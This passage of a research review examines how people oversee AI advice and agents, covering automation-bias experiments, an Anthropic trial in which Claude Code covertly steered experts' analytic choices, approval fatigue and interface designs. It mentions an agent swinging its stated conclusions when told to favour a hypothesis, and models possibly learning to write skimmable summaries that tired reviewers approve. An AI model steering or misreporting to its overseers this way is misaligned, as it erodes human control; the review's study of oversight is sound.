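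| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o with inserted errors | 3 of 6 cases | 44 AI-trained physicians | Reasoning score of 73.3%, against 84.9% with sound advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Simulated | 10%, 40%, 50%, then 100% | 48 physicians and final-year students | Accuracy fell from 81% to 58% |
| Vinas and colleagues | Simulated | Labels uninformative throughout | 223 self-reported physicians | Drug rated about 20 points more effective for "highly sensitive" patients |

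Most of these systems were wrong more often than a hospital would probably tolerate. Researchers need frequent errors because a physician who reviews 40 cases will probably see no errors if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time. But the high error rate may change how carefully people check the AI's recommendations.

Experiments in which wrong recommendations are common probably overstate how often people catch them, since people miss rare things more often than common ones. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the scans in the workflow showed cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the same radiologists later read all 100 scans in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer,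 and missed 12%.

The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than AI errors, and the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too. But a good AI's errors are rare, as cancers are in the clinic. If the same pattern holds for AI errors, a reviewer who catches 88% of them in an experiment might catch only 70% at work.

Recent errors may also keep people alert. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed. When one correct task came between the failure and the defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but people may never relax in an experiment where every second or third case contains an error.

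An AI's real errors also tend to occur in cases that people find hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used an AI that made its own mistakes. In 93 readings, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong diagnosis, but in 81 of these the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. If researchers plant errors in easy cases, professionals may catch more errors than they would in practice.

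In that trial, pathologists changed only 12 readings, or 0.2%, from right to wrong by adopting the AI's mistake. The 0.2% is a share of all readings, including those in which the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the mammography results. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, it can mislead reviewers in at most 1% of cases, even if they catch none of its errors. The share of AI errors that reviewers catch measures how well they check, while the share of all cases that go wrong measures how much harm results.

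*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a similar overall figure for medical experts who estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments, about 7%, while correct advice led them to correct a wrong one in another 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

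Experiments with planted errors may also understate how often people catch mistakes in practice. A physician at work can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. A missed diagnosis in an experiment hurts nobody, so participants may take less care. A long run of wrong recommendations can wear down a person's confidence, as it may have done in the heart-sound experiment, but one wrong recommendation a month probably would not.

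The argument that experiments overstate the catch rate has better evidence, because Evans and colleagues observed working radiologists who believed they were reading real patients' scans. How far it applies depends on the task, since their study is more like reading hundreds of similar mammograms than diagnosing one puzzling patient with plenty of time.

The best way to find out how often people catch wrong AI recommendations is to plant errors in their everyday work. Evans and colleagues inserted test cases into radiologists' work and suggest making this part of routine quality checks. The radiologists had agreed in advance to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. They learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal result. An organisation could insert wrong AI recommendations in the same way, as long as it stopped them from affecting a real person.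 The drawback is that this is slow. Estimating a catch rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 planted errors, so a department that inserted one a week would need almost two years.

### What experience protects against

Experience seems to help people resist some wrong recommendations. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as inexperienced radiologists did. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a scan was, which can lead to unnecessary tests.

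The other experiments give less reason to rely on senior staff. Neither work experience nor self-rated skill changed the results for heart sounds, although 11 experienced physicians are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The participants in the invented-drug experiments had worked for more than ten years on average but made the same kind of mistake as the internet volunteers.

Experience with AI may protect people even less than medical experience does. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed cases that the AI got wrong. Their accuracy was 63% without the AI and 53% with it. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points among clinicians who had used AI before and about 10 among those who had not. It fell by 6 points among physicians and 23 among advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, but the uncertainty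 ranges overlap widely, so the difference between professions may be due to chance.

A likely explanation is that expertise helps when the case itself gives the expert grounds to disagree. A senior radiologist can see that a scan looks harmless whatever category the software suggests. But the participants could not have known from experience how an invented drug worked, and experience listening to hearts does not teach a physician to notice that an AI's error rate has changed.

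## Studies of people approving the work of AI agents

In almost all of those experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Often nobody knows it when a person approves a whole analysis by an *AI agent*, a language model that plans a task and carries it out step by step with software tools. For example, if a welfare office asks an agent whether a training course helps claimants find work, the agent has to decide whether to count people who dropped out, how long to follow the others, and whether a part-time job counts as work. Each question has more than one defensible answer, and the official who signs the report adopts all of the agent's choices at once.

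Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter while the agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Measuring how often experts catch an agent's errors can't test this assumption, because neither option in these judgment calls is wrong. Researchers can instead change which option the agent favours and see whether the expert's choice changes with it.

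### A coin flip behind the advice

Anthropic studied this with its own agent, Claude Code, in a trial published in October 2026. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) gave data from a fictional farming cooperative to 50 specialists in causal inference (the use of statistics to find out what caused what). The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board had set a threshold of a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions each participant had to make.

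| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | How much more enrolled farms improved than the others | Levels of productivity, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to production |
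| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Each of the first four choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough for it to cross the board's threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants worked with the agent for about an hour and did not know about the coin flip.

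On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. That figure overstates the agent's influence, because half of the choices would have matched the coin by chance even if the agent had no influence. An option was 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative, which is a better measure. If nobody chose an option to defy the agent, the coin determined about 72% of the choices, and participants would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

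The analysts often let the agent settle questions they had no view on. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Even among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. This result probably comes from far fewer decisions, since the agent usually stated its preference first.

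The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points (p = 0.069), and a gap that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With roughly 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The agent also seemed to make participants more likely to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker still (23 points, p = 0.110).

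The earlier choices may have mattered more. The coin flips for the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance, and it covers 50 people at most, so the 82% is less certain than the 72-point effect. It does fit the design of the task, because an analyst who accepts the agent's measure, comparison, farms and weights has little left to decide once the estimate appears.

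When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The 15% figure is weaker evidence of self-deception than it looks, because people explaining why they chose yield per hectare normally give a reason without saying where they got it, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. The paper leaves open whether participants were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

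But it makes little difference to anyone reading the explanations. Wisconsin requires judges to give reasons that support a sentence independently of the risk score. An analyst in this trial could have satisfied a similar rule by repeating what the agent had said.

### Fewer serious mistakes with the agent

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) also reports that 55% of the trial's analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent.

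However, 新智元 reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, and that the 11 who worked without AI had chosen to do so. The researchers therefore did not randomise this comparison, although they did randomise the agent's preferences. The 55% is six of those 11 analysts, and the 6% is three of the other 50. A gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but analysts who turn down an agent may differ from the rest in skill, motivation or familiarity with current software.

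A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), observed 20 professionals thinking aloud as they used the same agent on a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so this study doesn't prove that delegation caused these differences either. Both results could be true if an agent prevents coding mistakes but its user loses track of whether the approach makes sense.

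The farming cooperative may well be better off with the agent if it mainly wants a competent calculation, but if it hired an analyst for an independent view of what "productivity" should mean, it mostly didn't get one.

### How far the result applies

The main reason for caution is that the agent had hidden instructions to favor one option. KIberblick notes that the agent rarely explained why a competent specialist might choose the other. An ordinary agent might explain the case for both options, and people might then follow it less often.

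Participants also did only one task, with synthetic data from an industry they didn't know. A farm economist might have had firmer views on yield. Nearly a third of participants had worked in analysis for two years or less. Those with more experience, education or self-rated skill were not reliably less influenced by the agent, but 50 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Late registration gives weaker protection against choosing an analysis after seeing the results. This matters more for borderline findings than for the 72-point effect, which no reasonable choice of analysis would remove.

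### Formal and real authority

A distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew in 1997 helps to interpret the trial. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager has the right to choose a project, and a subordinate can propose one. Learning enough about the projects takes effort. If the manager becomes informed with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate has real authority with probability

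(1 − E) × e

because an uninformed manager approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes. That is sensible if the two want roughly the same thing.

An AI agent nearly always has a proposal ready, so e is close to 1 and the person's real authority depends almost entirely on E. If an analyst properly works through both options for three decisions in ten, the analyst has real authority over those three. The agent has real authority over the other seven, even though the analyst's name is on all ten.

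On this account, deferring to the agent isn't necessarily lazy. Trying a second statistical method takes time, and the participants had no reason to think the agent's suggestion was worse than their own first idea. The model explains the switching less well, since a manager who knows which project is better should stick with it. Those participants may have had only a tentative preference, or the agent may have given them a good argument.

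The model also shows that approval without scrutiny is safe when the agent favours what the person would have wanted. The trial assigned the agent's preferences by coin flip, but an ordinary agent's preferences come from its training. A board that has never stated how it wants to measure productivity can't assume those preferences match its own.

The test in the SCHUFA judgment is already how strongly a lender relies on a credit score, even when the lender has formal authority over the decision. Applying that test to an agent's analysis would be harder, because a court would have to trace many small choices instead of comparing one score with one refusal.

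### Why several approvals can amount to one

A second analyst's judgment adds less than it seems to if both analysts use the same model. KIberblick reports that when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Two analysts who consult it will therefore usually start from the same advice.

Suppose three analysts face a choice on which experts are evenly split. If they work independently, all three will agree 25% of the time. If each has an agent that recommends the same option, and each follows the recommendation 86% of the time, all three will agree 64% of the time. If they follow it only 70% of the time, they will still all agree 37% of the time. A manager could easily take the unanimous answer as confirmation, though much of the agreement comes from the agent. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this "false consensus"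 when many teams rely on one model.

A second person who only reads the finished report is in a worse position, because the rejected option may not appear in it.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found more variety in what agents do. Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Codex varied its methods about as much as the human teams did. Claude Code ran 1,058 statistical models across its 20 attempts, nearly three times as many as Codex. Both agents' estimates were broadly similar to the humans'.

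This is consistent with the 91%. An agent that can run 50 models in one attempt may cover many methods every time, but an analyst who must settle on one measure of productivity will hear about the one the agent tends to choose. Asking an agent for many versions of an analysis may therefore be a better safeguard than asking several people to approve one version.

Using a second company's model does not guarantee independence. Codex and Claude Code differed from the human teams in the same direction on one outcome, a combined scale of support for social policy. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions than people did.

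They also found that an agent's conclusions can change even when its estimates don't. When they told Claude Code to look for findings that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates stayed essentially the same. A reviewer who recalculated every estimate would have found nothing wrong. To notice the problem, they would have had to check whether the agent had applied a fixed rule for turning estimates into a conclusion.

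### Approving, interrupting and switching approval off

Records of ordinary use cover far more people than the trial. By default, Claude Code asks users for approval before running commands or changing files. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. That rate could come from careful users who receive mostly harmless requests or from users who have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that approving so many requests leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

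Many users switch off approval requests. Anthropic examined millions of interactions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with at least 750 sessions used it more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% after about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

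Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt when something seems unusual. If so, they have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed, which may be a better use of their attention. But they may also interrupt more because the agent now does more without asking. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. The records don't include how many bad actions users missed, so it's unclear whether oversight got better or worse.

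*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) shows how much output users have to oversee, using data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users rated as experts by a classifier got about 3,200 words per prompt, while novices got 600. The people best able to judge the work therefore have the most to read, although their sessions also succeed more often.

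The classifier credited people with about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and the agent with about 80% of execution decisions, such as what code to write. These figures probably measure formal authority better than real authority, because the classifier works from the text of the session. If an analyst types "use yield per hectare" after the agent has argued for it, the decision may count as the analyst's.

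*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. As a shortcut, some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct, although tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. Developers also set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent. Planning early can let people settle a question before the agent does, though the switching in Anthropic's trial suggests that some people will drop their plan when the agent objects.

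### Where to ask for approval

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task. It recommends asking for human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and relaxing this requirement as an agent proves reliable. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, fewer requests give the person more time to become informed about each one, which raises E.

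Requiring approval only for irreversible actions works well for an action such as deleting a database. Only 0.8% of agents' actions appear to be irreversible, according to the software vendor Cosmic, so an organisation could closely review every irreversible action. But an analyst can reverse the choice of yield per hectare in seconds, so that choice would go through without approval, even though it could change what the board does.

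Organisations that rely on agents for analysis therefore also need a record of the choices that an agent could reasonably have made differently. Turner suggests instructing the agent to state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might disagree. Scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* also wanted to know how an agent had reached its answer, and some worried that it would retrieve only studies that supported a favoured hypothesis. An agent's list of choices may still be incomplete, because the agent may not recognise every choice it makes.

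### Whether approval work wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent makes people worse at overseeing it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue a goal, follow the agent's plan and judge the safety of each step while answering repeated requests. They argue that as the agent does more, the user knows less about the state of the work and loses skill.

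They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may lead models to write more of them, and reviewers will have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Anthropic's account of approval fatigue supports the claim about attention. The claim that months of supervising agents damages people's judgment relies more on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of automation, and the rise in interruptions is weak evidence against it. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it.

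They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often faster than anyone can follow. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't learn which requests deserve their attention.

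Some of their remedies take little effort, such as grouping related actions for review and making sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. They also suggest tracking whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much. They admit that this is workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to game it. A reviewer could, for example, leave a file open for five minutes without reading it.

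Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's work, but this can't measure how far people defer to the agent on questions without a right answer. An organisation could adapt the coin flip to measure that. With its staff's consent, it could randomise which of two defensible options its agents favour on routine analyses, then check how often the finished reports favour the same option. If they mostly do, the organisation should have someone settle those questions before the agent starts.

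## Experiments on how a recommendation is presented

An organisation that requires human approval can choose what the reviewer sees and when. It can show the AI's answer alone, add reasons or a probability, or withhold the answer until the reviewer has given their own. Designers hope that one of these arrangements will make reviewers check the output. A good design helps reviewers catch more of the AI's errors without making them use less of its correct advice, so an experiment needs to measure both.

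### Giving reasons

An explanation helps a reviewer reject a wrong answer only if the reasons given for wrong answers are visibly worse than those given for right ones. Designers expect explanations to expose bad reasoning in this way, but a language model can also write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images with and without an AI that classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

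| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, and none helped people tell the two situations apart. Written explanations gave the best results overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, the bare prediction would be the better choice for any AI less than about 58% accurate. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, making a similar point, that deferring to the AI helped because the team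 had managed to train a very good model.

The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Without AI, they got 11.5% right. The prediction alone raised that by about 26 points and the written explanation by about 18. The evidence is weak for Zewe's claims that clinicians did best with the prediction alone and that incorrect advice did not mislead them. A gap of 8 points would occur by chance about 27% of the time, and Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference is not statistically significant in the published version either. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but it was already too low to fall much. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have kept the same score.

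Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are unreliable can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

An AI's reasons seem to persuade people most on matters of opinion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 72 experts and 156 community screeners to decide which of 48 real health proposals should advance in a competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI when it judged a proposal on subjective criteria, but made no difference when it judged one on facts.

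Following the AI more often did not lead to better choices. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), another paper on the experiment, reported that decisions were no better with reasons than with bare recommendations, though both groups did better than people without AI. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the paper's newest version as finding that only the bare recommendations improved decisions. People given reasons more often followed the AI in rejecting proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The panel's opinion was the best standard available, but it doesn't prove that a project would have succeeded.

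Mouse movements suggest that a few people did use the AI's reasons to check its recommendations. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's factual grounds for rejection overrode it more often, especially when it gave reasons. They may have clicked more because they already disagreed, so this doesn't show that making everyone click would help.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Bakdash and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions. They did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone, regardless of how persuasive they were.

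### When reasons help

A study of 101 American radiologists seems to contradict these results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each radiologist 20 cases with scans. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise errors.

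The study's figures make that doubtful. When the AI's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time when shown the reasoning and 30.6% when shown the short answer. The AI was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%), and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often. Among cases where the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for the AI's accuracy still found one. The reasoning may well have improved radiologists' diagnoses, but probably by giving them better advice and more grounds to accept it.

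Explanations did raise the catch rate in one experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 80 people ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right.

| What people saw | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
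|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw the AI's explanation did better on both measures, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference in accuracy was too large to attribute to chance.

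The same kind of explanation failed on visual puzzles in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. In one of the team's experiments, 27 people answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the answer and was 49% with the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation. In another experiment, people who saw a language model's explanation corrected only 16% of the model's errors.

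The difference probably depends on how easily a person can check the explanation. A logic question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, and following an argument takes less work than constructing one. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a general rule that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task. In a visual puzzle, checking a sentence about the pattern can take as much effort as solving the puzzle.

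*Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, a doctoral thesis (Zhang, 2025), reports an experiment in which 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Explanations based on features of the text made people less likely to accept wrong advice on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as the biographies got harder. On the hardest ones, the explanations tended to make matters worse. People can use an explanation to confirm an answer they already suspect, but if they have no idea of the answer, they have nothing to compare the explanation with.

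An explanation can also prompt people to override an AI when they shouldn't. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode the AI 4.5 points more often when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted task-relevant features. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

Some reviewers choose not to see why an AI made its recommendation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, and whether race or gender had played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. A bank that pays its staff this way can't assume they will read the explanations it provides.

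### Showing probabilities

A probability is supposed to help the reviewer see which outputs deserve a closer look. This works only if the probability is reasonably well calibrated and the reviewer responds to it sensibly.

On the logic questions, showing probabilities mostly made people reject more advice, both correct and incorrect. People who saw probabilities corrected 7.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than people who saw the answer alone, but accepted 7.5 points fewer of the correct ones. Since most of the advice was correct, their overall accuracy was slightly lower.

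The results were more promising for the visual puzzles, where people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the errors, the highest rate of any group, and reached 60.5% accuracy. However, the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the difference in error correction narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). The explanations also came from a language model and the probabilities from a different model, so the two groups did not receive the same advice.

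Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the system had used the probabilities itself. It would have accepted the AI's answer when the most likely option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The share of errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5% to 31.2%, but the share of correct answers accepted would have risen from 76% to 95%. The gain would have come from taking decisions away from people, without making them better at checking. The researchers worked out this policy after the experiment, so it still needs testing on new cases.

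### Reducing a score to yes or no

Loan specialists' decisions improved little when they saw an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, but improved more when they were told only whether the estimate was above a threshold. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited about 150 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or refuse applications based on real loans. The AI was trained on the records of 300,000 borrowers. Each specialist decided ten applications without AI, ten with the AI's estimate, and thirty with only a yes-or-no signal of whether the estimate was above a threshold, which was 30% for ten applications, 50% for ten and 70% for ten.

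Specialists were right 74% of the time with the 50% cutoff, 70% with the full estimate and 68% without AI. They did no better with the other two cutoffs than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster with the 50% cutoff than with the full estimate.

Less information can help because people misuse the detail. Suppose 100 applicants each have an estimated chance of repaying above 50%: 30 have a 55% chance and 70 have a 90% chance. A cautious specialist who requires at least 65% refuses the first 30, although more than half of them would repay. A specialist who is told only that all 100 are above 50% approves everyone, because their average chance is about 80%. That gives about three more correct decisions. If the cutoff were 70% instead, those 30 would be grouped with much riskier applicants, and the specialist would refuse them again.

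The 50% cutoff suited this experiment because both kinds of mistake cost the same. A bank that loses more on a default than on a refused customer would need a higher cutoff. Whoever picks the cutoff therefore makes part of the decision in advance, and a specialist who sees only "yes" can't apply a different one.

The result also depends on the specialists having no information that the AI lacked. Their opinions added nothing to its estimate, and the AI alone would have been right 82% of the time. A yes-or-no signal could therefore improve their decisions only by getting them to follow the AI more closely, which is the opposite of a reviewer's purpose. A specialist who knows something the AI doesn't, such as that an applicant is about to start a better job, needs to know whether the estimate is 51% or 99% to judge whether that fact should change the decision.

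A third category could partly solve this problem. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that turns an estimated chance of passing into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". The last label marks the cases where the AI is least certain, but it doesn't flag errors the AI makes with confidence.

### Answering before the AI does

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought cognitive forcing into research on AI advice in 2021, with an experiment in which people judged the nutritional content of meals. According to Zhang, they tested designs that show the recommendation only after people have entered their own answer, or only after a delay. These designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but users disliked them, both in this experiment and in later studies.

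The procedure also takes time, which is hard to avoid. A radiologist who must reach a full diagnosis before seeing the AI's has already done all the work the AI might have saved. An organisation that bought the software to clear a backlog has a strong reason to drop the procedure.

Later tests with professionals have not shown a clear benefit from answering before seeing the AI's output. In the heart-sound trial described earlier, answering first did not help participants resist a failing AI. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to judge each skin image before or after seeing the AI's prediction, and their final accuracy was almost the same either way. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied the order for a minority of loan decisions and found no systematic effect.

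Xu and colleagues still call their results clear evidence for having people answer before they see the AI's prediction, because more of the people who saw the AI first were right only when the AI was right. The difference was 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations. But each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and a physician who misdiagnosed those images independently of the AI would also have counted as deferring to it. The accuracy results are better evidence, and they show no benefit from answering first.

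One possible reason for the weak results is that answering first also makes people less likely to accept good advice. In the first puzzle experiment, where everyone answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. This resistance helps only if confident people are usually right. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Answering first is therefore more likely to help when the reviewer is skilled and the AI is unreliable than when the reviewer needs the AI's help.

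### Supporting the steps before a decision

The AI can also help with the work that leads up to a decision without recommending one. Zhang studied this with *diversions*, in which airline pilots have to land somewhere other than their destination because of a medical emergency, a fault or bad weather. Pilots told Zhang that gathering the facts is the hard part, and that choosing an airport is fairly easy once they have them.

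Zhang therefore built four versions of an assistant for 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The first was a plain table of nearby airports and their data. The second recommended airports when an emergency began. The third gave hints throughout the flight, such as a storm on the way to one airport, but made no recommendations. The fourth combined hints and recommendations. In one scenario, the AI's assessment favoured Hanover because it did not account for heavy traffic there.

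Pilots who got only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than those with the plain table. Pilots who got hints, with or without recommendations, did better than the recommendation group but worse than the table group. Zhang argues that a recommendation makes people reason backwards, looking for reasons why Hanover might be right, whereas hints let them build a plan from the facts. Recommendations saved no time compared with hints alone, because pilots had to stop and review them.

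The study had only about eight pilots per version and one scenario with a planted flaw, so the exact ranking could change. The plain table's success weakens the case for any form of AI advice, including Zhang's hints, because it suggests that much of the benefit came from putting scattered information on one screen, which doesn't require an AI to judge the airports.

Zhang also describes a redesigned sepsis tool that suggests laboratory tests to make the diagnosis more certain, instead of declaring that a patient has sepsis. This is a promising way to use an unvalidated model, because the test results are evidence independent of the model. It is unclear whether the redesigned tool leads to better treatment than an ordinary recommendation.

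Another proposal is for the AI to set out the case for each option and leave the choice to the person. According to Zhang, the best-known version, Evaluative AI, had no working system when the thesis was written. In the radiology study, listing several options did not stop radiologists from adopting wrong diagnoses. One group saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, much like the lists of options that the FDA preferred in 2022. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% of the time if the explanation was also wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop looking for other diagnoses. However, the list ranked the diagnoses by likelihood, so it still recommended one over the others, and an unranked list might work differently.

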